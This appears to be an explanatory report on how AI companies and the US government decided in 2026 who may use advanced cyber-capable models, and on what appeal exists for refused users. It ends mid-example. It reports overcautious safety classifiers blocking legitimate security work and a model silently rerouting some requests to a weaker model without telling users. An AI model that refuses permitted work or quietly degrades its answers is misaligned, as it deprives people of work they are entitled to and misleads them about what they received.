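# Appeals and independent review of decisions about who may use advanced AI models

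## What an access decision is and who makes it

An access decision is a decision to grant, refuse, narrow, suspend or withdraw a person's or organisation's use of an AI model or some of its capabilities. The gatekeeper is whoever makes that decision, usually the company that built the model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since June 2026, the US government has sometimes been the gatekeeper too. The refused user is the person or organisation the decision goes against, whether a new applicant or an existing customer whose account is closed.

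Companies can decide who uses their strongest models because they keep those models on computers they control. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can filter those requests or shut a customer out. It doesn't have this control over a model that anyone can download. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that people can share such a model worldwide and nobody can take it back.

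### Why developers hold some capabilities back

Almost all software contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Finding such a flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user could be a programmer preparing a repair or someone looking for a way in, and it is impossible to tell which from the words alone.

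For decades the problem stayed small because skilled people were scarce, but AI has changed that. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the fault. The maintainers have since fixed both.

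A gatekeeper for a tool like this can make two kinds of mistake. A false refusal turns away or bans a user who should have had access, such as a hospital's security team. A false grant lets in a user who should not have had it. According to Kembery and colleagues, lax access makes safeguards easier to break and leaves the authorities with less idea of who is using what. They say tight access prevents useful applications from being built, stops safety researchers from doing their work, and leaves a few organisations with most of the control over the technology.

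One answer is to let defenders in first. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who work on AI and security policy, coined the term "differential access" in 2025 for a strategy of shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It comes in three strengths:

- Promote access suits low-risk capabilities. The developer opens them to everyone, or goes further and pays or helps chosen defenders to adopt them.
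- Manage access suits the middle of the range. The developer checks who its users are and controls which capabilities each of them can reach.
- Deny by default suits capabilities that would give an attacker something like the power of a state. The developer refuses everyone except a few defenders, whom it vets closely and monitors all the time.

The choice depends on the user as well as the model. An organisation's claim to access is stronger the more other people depend on it, and weaker if it could not keep the tool secure. Under "promote access", the developer needs a reason to keep someone out, whereas "deny by default" requires the applicant to give a reason to be let in.

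In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) defend managed access because it lets defenders find and repair flaws during the months before attackers get the same capability. They acknowledge that it delays benefits, makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, and creates a sharp divide between organisations that have the model and those that do not. They also think those months are wasted unless someone helps hospitals, water utilities and ports, few of which can turn access to a model into better defences on their own.

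### The sequence of events in 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot in which security workers who proved their identity would run into fewer refusals.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed on 7 April and was much narrower. The company did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had already chosen the launch partners when it announced them, but maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first cohort leaned heavily towards large US firms.

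The second round made the rule of selection clearer. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries thinly covered before, such as power, water and healthcare. A successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people. Because the test was how much damage a breach would do, a small security firm with a spotless record could fail it even if nobody doubted the firm's honesty. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying for access by many organisations.

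By then the government was already involved. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 organisations to the first 50 or so. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gave two reasons: the risk of misuse, and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. Anthropic denied the second, telling reporters that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If this account of the White House's reasons is right, the 70 organisations were waiting partly because of limited computing power, which has no bearing on whether they would have misused the model.

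On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, and the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

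These restrictions did not last. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the controls on Anthropic's models were about to be lifted. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same for GPT-5.6, after testing by a centre within the Commerce Department. The government continued to have a part in choosing users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a mid-July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of cybersecurity partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. By September the White House had a "trusted partner" programme for companies that wanted the most advanced models before public release (The Information, *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*). It had finished its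 testing framework in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Four kinds of access decision

The most visible kind of access decision is a refusal to admit someone to a restricted tier, which offers stronger models or fewer safeguards to vetted users only. In 2026, a security worker described such a refusal on OpenAI's community forum, in a thread titled *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The worker had held trusted access since April and needed to move it to a new account. After passing the identity check, they kept getting a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was "ineligible at this time".

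The company decides here, based mainly on who the applicant is and what they want to do. For individuals, Biometric Update lists a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those banks run, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, with an outside firm, Persona, handling the verification. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The amount of human review varies. The forum user was refused on the same day they created the account, which suggests that software made the decision. By contrast, in the top tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for testers of systems such as power grids, the company and the US government together review every application in depth.

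Someone whose account is banned loses access even to the ordinary models, which a person turned down for a restricted tier can normally keep using. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic uses ID checks for certain features and can ban accounts that fail the check or try to connect from unsupported places. An engineer who tries to connect while traveling in an unsupported country could therefore lose an account. The company again makes the decision, based on a document, a live selfie or the origin of a connection, all of which software can process before any employee looks at the file.

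In the third kind of decision, the user keeps their account but a single request is blocked or rerouted. This is done by a safety classifier, which is software that reads requests or outputs and scores how dangerous they are. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its writer was studying a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which targeted Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. When the writer asked Claude Code to explain part of the worm's code, it returned a policy block with a link to Anthropic's vetted programme. Rerouting is milder than blocking. When a user of Fable 5 asks about certain high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had set the rerouting cautiously at launch and that it would also affect some legitimate security work.

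Software decides whether to block a request as it comes in, based largely on the text. Someone writing a worm and someone trying to stop it might send much the same words. Staff decide in advance what danger score triggers a block, and people sometimes review the result afterwards. For example, Anthropic by default makes human review of automated flags a condition of its vetted programme.

The fourth kind comes from a government, as an order or a list of approved customers. GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a list. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to hold the model back from general release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released it to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI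 told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names to the government, which gave feedback (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Officials were therefore judging named companies, and critics complained that they did so without published criteria.

It is unclear who decided which customers got access. News reports said the government was approving customers, but OpenAI wrote only of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds more like keeping officials informed than seeking their approval. A company missing from the list could not have told from the outside whether OpenAI had never proposed it or an official had removed it.

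An order can restrict access without naming anyone. The June directive applied by nationality, so nobody had to assess individual users. It also affected many people it was not aimed at. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

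### The case for governing access in its own right

Two papers had called for rules on access decisions before any of these programmes began. Kembery and colleagues called the subject model access governance and defined it as deciding which groups should have what style of access to which aspects of a model, and under what circumstances. Aspects are the things a developer could share, such as the model's outputs, code or weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work). Styles are ways of using them, from chatting to retraining. The groups range from the company's own staff through auditors and governments to the general public. Kembery and colleagues consider "open" and "closed" too crude as categories, since a developer can give one group one style of access and give everyone else none.

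Their argument starts from the harm that errors on either side can do. They add that experts have little data on what each style of access enables and disagree about how to decide, but that research could narrow the disagreement. They expect access decisions to go badly if nothing is done, because companies may have a financial reason to choose differently from what society would want, legislation is slow and contested, and each country will take its own approach.

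In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called access decisions at the leading developers "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". For example, OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed wanted each company to publish a Responsible Access Policy. The company would test what a model can do under each style of access, assess the risk from each category of user, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting and revoking access.

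Some of this has since happened. Anthropic now publishes the evidence it expects from applicants to most of its tiers, including which professional certificates it accepts from testers. But both papers are about whether categories of people, such as independent researchers, should have a given kind of access. They offer little to an individual researcher whom a sensible rule misjudges. Kembery and colleagues come closest, suggesting that governments consider how to help "victims of access retraction".

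### The five parts of an appeal

In an appeal, the refused user asks someone to review the decision in their own case and change it if it is wrong. Contestability is the ability to do this effectively, and it depends on five things.

1. Notice. The refused user learns that there has been a decision and what it was. A ban announces itself. A rerouted request may not, unless the company tells the user that a different model answered.
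2. Reasons. A statement of reasons tells the refused user which facts and which rule the decision rests on. The message on OpenAI's forum falls short of one, because it offered two possible explanations, a failed identity check and an ineligible account, without choosing between them.
3. A chance to answer. The refused user can correct a fact, send a document or argue that the rule does not fit the case, and can do so before the second decision.
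4. A reviewer with power to change the result. In an internal appeal this is other staff of the same gatekeeper, and in an outside review it is a body the gatekeeper does not control. A support agent who can only repeat the first answer does not count. Reviewers also differ in how far they defer to the first decision, from deciding the case afresh to asking only whether the decision was reasonable. Lawyers call this the standard of review.
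5. A remedy. This is what the refused user gets on winning. It might be restored access, a corrected record, or a new decision by a fixed date. For the writer with the worm it would have been an explanation of the code while the worm was still spreading.

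## Checking what recourse AI companies offer now

As of early December 2026, security workers rejected from OpenAI's or Anthropic's vetted cybersecurity programme can often reapply, but neither company documents a way to appeal the rejection. Both companies do hear appeals of other decisions. Anthropic hears them from people whose accounts it has banned, and OpenAI from people it has stopped from sharing a customised chatbot.

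A second application is a poor substitute for an appeal because it repeats the same checks. Reapplying helps a tester who has since earned a certificate, or someone who has renewed a lapsed subscription. It helps much less if the applicant qualified all along, because nobody has to check the first decision for mistakes.

### Fable 5's unannounced downgrades

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers had found a disclosure in the card that Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. Someone using Fable 5 to build their own AI system might get an answer from a less capable model. An engineer who got a weak answer might have blamed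 their own wording, and a researcher comparing models might have recorded the weaker model's work as Fable 5's.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic kept the restriction. It said its terms forbid using its models to build competing systems, and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

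Anthropic apologised for the secrecy the day after the release and agreed to end it. It said that from that week, users would see when a flagged request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who connect their own software to the model through the company's API would also get a reason for each refusal. The system card had already disclosed that downgrades happened, but users had not been told when one affected them. Anthropic's statement offered no way to dispute a flag, so an engineer whose ordinary programming is mistakenly flagged as frontier research can do little except reword the request.

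A block notice can at least link to a next step, as the worm researcher's did. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduced a similar notice from April, which gave "violative cyber content" as the reason for the block. Helton applied to the vetted programme, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later.

That next step can depend on where the customer uses the model. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude Opus 4.8 now blocked most of their prompts. When they applied to Anthropic for an exemption and named Cursor as their tool, Anthropic told them to ask Cursor for the form, but they could not find one there. Cursor replied that it was working on this and would offer it to Enterprise teams first. Anthropic still requires people who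 use Claude through another company's product to get an enrolment link from that company.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber pilot, which opened in February, is now called Daybreak. OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and added two tiers on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Users of Daybreak Blue, the tier for defence, get fewer refusals when they analyse malicious software, sort through reported flaws or respond to an attack. Daybreak Red is for people who break into systems with the owner's permission, and it includes models specialised for cybersecurity. One of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

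Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have it as an exception. Blue does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so independent researchers have no way to apply for fewer refusals on those two, however good their record. An appeal about a researcher's own case would not help, because the rule excludes individuals in general from applying.

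To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords. They also need a hardware key, a small physical device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet the account-security conditions. Under these conditions, someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

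An applicant who fails OpenAI's verification gets a message about identity or eligibility, with instructions to contact support if they think it is a mistake. But under OpenAI's rules as of November 2026, support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. They can help if the verification page stalls or fails to load. The message doesn't distinguish these faults from a refusal, so applicants can't easily tell which has happened.

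In the summer of 2026, a security researcher reported being refused access to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. They said that they worked for a large company, that Anthropic had approved them for its programme instantly, and that the identity check had succeeded. The page kept prompting them to retry, and they did so four or five times before an OpenAI representative replied that the programme did "not support retries or appeals". The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by first applying as an organisation by accident. A colleague on the same team had been approved after a few tries on different devices.

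The rule has changed since then. OpenAI's help page still had the sentence about retries and appeals in August. By November OpenAI had removed it, and a refused applicant could submit again if the verification page offered another attempt. OpenAI did not add a way to appeal. The researcher could now resubmit, as the page had been telling them to, but was no more likely to learn what was wrong.

Another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, describes a case that retrying probably can't fix. A Russian citizen born in Estonia who has always lived there bought a €94 security key to meet OpenAI's conditions. The identity check then rejected every photo of their Estonian residence permit, regardless of lighting or angle. An employee allowed to accept a different document might resolve this in minutes.

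The thread began with a user whose access OpenAI had removed on 7 July because their paid plan had lapsed. OpenAI's email explained this and said they could restore the plan and apply again. They did, using the same identity documents as before, but kept getting the same failure message. The email had told them to contact support about any error, but support said it could not override the result. With no further information, people in the thread began guessing at the rules. One had concluded that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts, which is not among its published conditions.

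OpenAI may have a good reason not to explain its checks, since a fraudster could use an explanation to get past them, but that reason doesn't cover everything users have asked for. One person posting in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* had saved the traffic between their browser and OpenAI's servers, which listed their account as eligible and their verification as failed. They asked whether the failure matched the final result of Persona's identity check, and wrote that confirmation would satisfy them even without a reason. Comparing the two records would have revealed nothing about how OpenAI judges applicants. Support staff replied several times that they could not override results and that appeals were unavailable.

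Organisations are somewhat better placed than individuals. They go through a separate intake, and OpenAI tells them to raise eligibility questions with their account team, so they have a contact inside the company. Approved individuals and organisations can also report a single blocked request. If the work was clearly defensive, OpenAI asks them to send support the error message, the request ID and a short description with the sensitive parts removed. They can therefore explain their case, while an individual who is refused admission has no organised way to do so.

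### The approvals that OpenAI removed in August

On 19 August 2026, people who had been using Daybreak Blue for days or weeks found that they no longer had access. Several wrote in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had received no email and that the page now prompted them to restart verification. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", that it had notified them by email, and that they would have to verify again.

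The second verification failed for some of them. One user had had access for more than a month before losing it. Support confirmed that the technical issue was the cause and told the user to reapply, but on the new check the user was found ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. Two others reported that they could no longer start the process after three failed attempts. People who verified again without trouble had little reason to post, so the thread doesn't show how common these failures were.

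OpenAI calls the episode "our error" on its help page and apologises. It also warns that it will review each new application under its current requirements and that reapplying does not guarantee restored access. OpenAI says it corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, but it remains unclear what the error was. The faulty process may have let in people it should have stopped, in which case a fresh check makes sense and some of the later refusals may have been right. Or OpenAI may have cancelled sound approvals. Users who lost access could not tell which had happened to them, and could not reach anyone with the power to find out and act on it.

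OpenAI handled an earlier mistake very differently. On 5 June it wrongly suspended some accounts. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice, records that OpenAI restored the accounts, emailed the users and closed the incident after 2 hours and 42 minutes. The two cases may not be equivalent, because in June OpenAI knew that the suspensions were wrong. Still, it restored those users' access without asking them to qualify again.

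### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). For six months the company made exceptions through Project Glasswing and a vetted programme with a single level of access. On 6 October it divided that programme into three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. It is the only tier open to individuals.
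- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission, or write the tools for doing so. Each can have up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that banks use to transfer money. The limit is 25 users.

Anthropic's October rules list five grounds on which an organisation might not qualify. Its main business may fall outside defence. Anthropic may be unable to confirm who the organisation is and what it does. The organisation may operate somewhere with a high risk that the capabilities will leak or that someone will force it to hand over access. It may mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, with whom Anthropic takes a "more cautious approach". Finally, it may not meet the requirements for the tier it chose, which get stricter as the level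 of access rises.

This is far more than OpenAI tells its applicants, but it is a list of possible reasons, and Anthropic does not commit to telling applicants which one applied. Applicants need to know because they can answer some of these grounds and not others. A company that Anthropic could not identify can send its registration papers, but one in a country whose government could seize its access can't do anything about that, and knowing the reason would save it some trouble.

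Refused applicants can also look for a likely reason in the evidence Anthropic asks for. A small testing firm without one of the recognised accreditations can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes details of its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent piece of client work. If a refused firm lacks one of these, that is a likely reason for the refusal. But Anthropic warns that meeting the list does not guarantee approval, so a firm can meet every requirement and still be refused without knowing why.

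In October Anthropic aimed to reply to every application within seven business days. By December its targets were two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and it had no target for Specialized Access. Red Team reviews were taking longer than usual because of high demand. Anthropic may reply by asking for more information, so an applicant can fill a gap before it decides. Someone who applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while they wait.

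Anthropic tells refused applicants to keep using the general models and any tier they already have, and to reapply after seven days if something has changed or their evidence is stronger. Its instructions don't describe an appeal. The seven-day wait is short, and a firm that sent the wrong document may well find reapplying quicker than an appeal. But a firm that was wrongly refused despite sending the right document has no stronger evidence to add.

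The US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access. Anthropic does not name the agency involved or say who decides if it and the government disagree. If the government can block an application, Anthropic's staff could not reverse the refusal even if the company set up an appeal. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without new approval for the models they already use, so the full review applies to newcomers.

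Anthropic can also take access away. The October rules said only that it "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". The December version ties this to activity that violates Anthropic's policies, but adds that the company may act at any time and in its "sole discretion". That clause does not commit Anthropic to warning the user first or hearing their explanation. If monitoring software flags a team's authorised break-in as a real attack, the team could lose access mid-job.

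### Appeals against bans and sharing restrictions

Users have more recourse when Anthropic bans their whole account. They can log in with the banned account and fill out an appeal form, and the company's Safeguards team can investigate why the account was disabled. Anthropic says common causes are repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can click a button to request a review. A user who has only received a warning can dispute it by email.

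Anthropic sets no deadline for replying to appeals, and warns on its page that replies are taking longer than normal. It does not say whether the person who imposed a ban also reviews the appeal, or how much the banned user learns about the conduct that led to the ban. It does publish counts of bans and appeals, which the vetted programme lacks.

A person banned for breaking the rules can appeal, but a person refused extra access cannot. One justification for this difference is that the refused applicant can still use the ordinary models. That is fair for most customers, but it is a weaker justification for security workers, because the ordinary models block most of their work. A security worker who loses extra access but keeps the account also seems unable to use Anthropic's appeal form, which is for accounts it has disabled.

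OpenAI's general advice to people whose access to a model is limited offers even less help. It suggests that they check whether they have broken the terms of service, strengthen the security of their account and wait a few hours. A user who does this may regain access without ever learning why they lost it.

The most complete of these procedures is for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can share. If OpenAI decides that a GPT may violate its policies and stops it from being shared, it emails the owner a link to appeal, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. The owner can instead edit the GPT to comply and try to share it again. During an appeal, the owner may still be able to use the GPT privately but cannot change it. The owner can cancel the appeal at any time, and OpenAI emails them the outcome.

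In its appeals procedure for custom GPTs, OpenAI has repeated the text about approved appeals under the heading for denied ones, so an owner whose appeal fails is not told what to do next. This will affect few people after 11 December 2026, when OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs. The procedure does show that OpenAI can accept appeals, let people keep part of what they had while they wait, and tell them the result. Sharing disputes are easier to review than access disputes, because the reviewer can inspect the GPT itself and does not have to judge a stranger's identity and intentions. But OpenAI could still give refused Daybreak applicants an appeal form and a reply.

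The table sets the procedures against the five parts of an appeal. "None documented" means that the company's published instructions describe no such step.

| Decision | Notice | Reasons | Chance to answer | Reviewer with power to change the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses an individual Daybreak access | Message on screen | Two possible explanations in one message; no details of the checks | Another attempt, if the page offers one | None documented; support cannot override | A new decision, with no guarantee |
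| OpenAI removes Daybreak access over a lapsed plan or security setting | Revocation notice | The notice identifies the requirement | Fix the problem and reapply | None documented | A new decision, with no automatic restoration |
| OpenAI blocks an approved Daybreak user's request | Safety message, refusal or error code | General category at most | Report to support with a description of the work | Support takes reports; its powers are not stated | Not stated |
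| Anthropic refuses a Cyber Verification Program application | Email | Published list of possible grounds | Possible request for information first; reapply after seven days | None documented | A new decision; any lower tier granted stays in place |
| Anthropic downgrades an AI-research request to Fable 5 | Visible since June 2026 | Given on the API | None announced | None announced | None announced |
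| Anthropic bans an account | Shown at login | General causes published | Appeal form | Safeguards team | Not stated; no deadline |
| OpenAI restricts a custom GPT from sharing | Email | Policy or brand violation; level of detail not stated | Appeal form, or edit the GPT | OpenAI; reviewer not identified | Sharing options if successful; private use may continue meanwhile |

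## Deciding which refusals should be open to appeal

Whether Anthropic and OpenAI should hear appeals from people they refuse access to a restricted tier depends on what an appeal can achieve and how much harm results when a reviewer admits the wrong person. There are four main reasons to offer appeals, and an appeal that serves one may do nothing for the others.

### Correcting mistakes

TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for people who moderate online platforms, puts the correction of wrong decisions first. How many an appeal can correct depends on where the mistakes come from. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, list several sources of error in decisions that rely on software. They had US government decisions in mind, such as who gets veterans' benefits, but the same errors can occur in access decisions:

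- The facts about the person are wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.
- A member of staff misreads what the software recommended.
- The software doesn't apply the organisation's own rule correctly.
- The software learned from inaccurate or biased examples.
- The software works with probabilities, so some results are wrong even when everyone has done their job.

Appeals work well when a refusal rests on wrong facts or a misread recommendation, because a reviewer with the right document can see the mistake. They work less well when the software is faulty, because a reviewer can let one applicant through but the software will go on refusing similar people. When the original decision was a reasonable guess that turned out wrong, an appeal helps only if the reviewer has information the software lacked.

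Security workers who are refused access can often name an employer who will vouch for them, or show a contract with the client whose systems they test. Someone whose single request was blocked may have little to offer on appeal beyond an explanation of why they sent it.

Reviewers also need to know how the original decision was made. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep records of each version of their software, so that they can reproduce a challenged decision from the same inputs. Without those records, a reviewer can make a new decision but can't find out what was wrong with the original.

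### Fairness to the refused user

No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, compares AI tools to public libraries because people increasingly need them for school and work. It wants companies that ban someone to give that person clear reasons, a real human review, access to their data and a way to be reinstated. It does not ask companies to drop their safety measures.

The campaign began after Anthropic banned the founder's father, a paying customer in California. By the family's account, he spent three to four weeks appealing and sent several follow-up emails, but no human responded. In the final reply, Anthropic said it could not reinstate him because of a violation of its usage policy, but did not explain what he had done. He also had no way to export his conversations. Only the family has told this story, and the ban may have been correct. But if their account is accurate, he was able to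 appeal but could not answer the accusation because nobody told him what it was.

The underlying legal principle is due process, which holds that an authority should follow a fair procedure before it takes something away from someone. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest decisions made by AI. US proposals at the time relied mostly on checks of whole systems, such as audits. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right alongside such checks, and they see merit in applying it to private companies. Precedents for this include the US law that lets people dispute credit card charges.

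The main objection is that a company may choose its customers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) attributes this view to Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of closed models, who "argue they should decide who gets to access AI". The Stimson Center, a think tank, criticises that position, but the "sole discretion" clause in Anthropic's vetted programme is consistent with Anthropic holding it. Most businesses can turn a customer away without a hearing, and the constitutional guarantees that Landau and colleagues rely on apply to government decisions.

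This objection is strongest when the customer can go elsewhere. It is weaker when both OpenAI and Anthropic refuse a security tester, who may not find a comparable model. It is weaker still when the White House has approved the customer list, because the company is then no longer the only one choosing its customers.

### Holding the gatekeeper to account

Anthropic's choice of partners for Project Glasswing gave some organisations a head start on attackers and an advantage over competitors who were left out. The Stimson Center warns that restricting access in this way concentrates control over AI in a few companies and government agencies. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but worries about how less well-meaning companies could use the precedent.

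Some critics of Glasswing go further and argue that no company should make these choices, because every criterion becomes political. If the rule is that credible defenders come first, an American company will probably think of the firms that run infrastructure for American consumers, while someone in a smaller country might think first of their own government's cybersecurity agency. If the company favoured democracies instead, its staff would have to decide which governments count and what to do about an ally that is becoming less democratic. These critics want an outside body, answerable to an elected government, to set the criteria.

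An appeal can't settle what the criteria should be. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic had properly applied Glasswing's test of potential damage to a particular water utility, but a reviewer on Anthropic's staff is in no position to replace the test. Appeals still put some pressure on the gatekeeper, because it has to write its criteria down before anyone can show that it misapplied them, and a firm that loses out to a rival has good reason to look for favouritism.

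### Finding faults that affect many people

Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track how many decisions people challenge and why. A high rate of challenges may mean that a system should be redesigned or shut down. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article about the same project, adds that finding such faults can save money in the long run.

Winning an appeal doesn't automatically fix the process that made the wrong decision. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's software, enforcing a rule that people must use their real names, repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Many of them appealed, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software stayed the same. Facebook changed the process only after users went to the press.

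Each successful appeal there fixed one account but not the underlying fault. To find and fix such a fault, someone has to compare appeals and have the authority to change the software. Such a person could have helped OpenAI in August, when people who had lost their Daybreak access in the same technical failure began failing the new check.

### What a second look costs

Attackers could use appeals to work out the criteria for approval. Someone with several false identities could apply under each, appeal every refusal and compare the results. OpenAI makes this harder by keeping its checks secret. But both companies already let people reapply, which carries much the same risk, because an applicant can change one document and see whether the decision changes. An appeal adds risk mainly when the result comes with an explanation, and a gatekeeper can reduce that risk by allowing each verified person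 only one appeal.

Appeals also take skilled people's time. No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans. That is roughly 280 appeals a day, and about 30 for every account restored. Judging whether someone is a genuine security tester probably takes longer than reviewing an ordinary ban, and Anthropic is already behind on its Red Team applications.

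In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing forum on Reddit with more than 29 million users, to test a way to reduce the load of appeals. Over four months in 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers randomly assigned 438 to the usual process, in which appeals go straight to the moderators. The other 442 had to fill in a form first. It asked which rule they had broken, why, what they would do differently, and which of five comments the forum should allow.

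The form typically took less than five minutes, but only 131 people completed it, so the moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read. They granted 48 appeals in the usual group and 42 in the form group, a difference that could be due to chance. People whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish the form. Only 5 of the 57 people who had opened with an abusive message finished it.

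A similar form would probably save an AI company time, but it would be poor at filtering out attackers. An angry Reddit user may not think r/pics is worth five minutes, but a criminal who wants help breaking into banks has good reason to fill in a form carefully. The form could also put off people whose appeals should succeed. Atreja and colleagues note that the Reddit form was in English and may have been harder for people with another first language.

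The most serious objection is that wrongly granting access may do irreversible harm. Ee and Kraprayoon's "deny by default" strategy for the most dangerous capabilities is based on this concern. A company that discovers its mistake after a week can close the account, but it can't recover stolen data or erase an attacker's knowledge of a security flaw. It can usually correct a wrongful refusal later, although that would be too late for a hospital that criminals attacked in the meantime.

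The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that models anyone can download are six to nine months behind closed ones. If so, refusing an attacker only delays them by months, and a wrongly refused defender most needs the model during those same months. Wrongly approving an attacker and wrongly refusing a defender therefore both do the most harm soon after a model is released.

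### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that screening refuses 90 of the malicious applicants and 8% of the 9,900 legitimate ones, which is 792 people.

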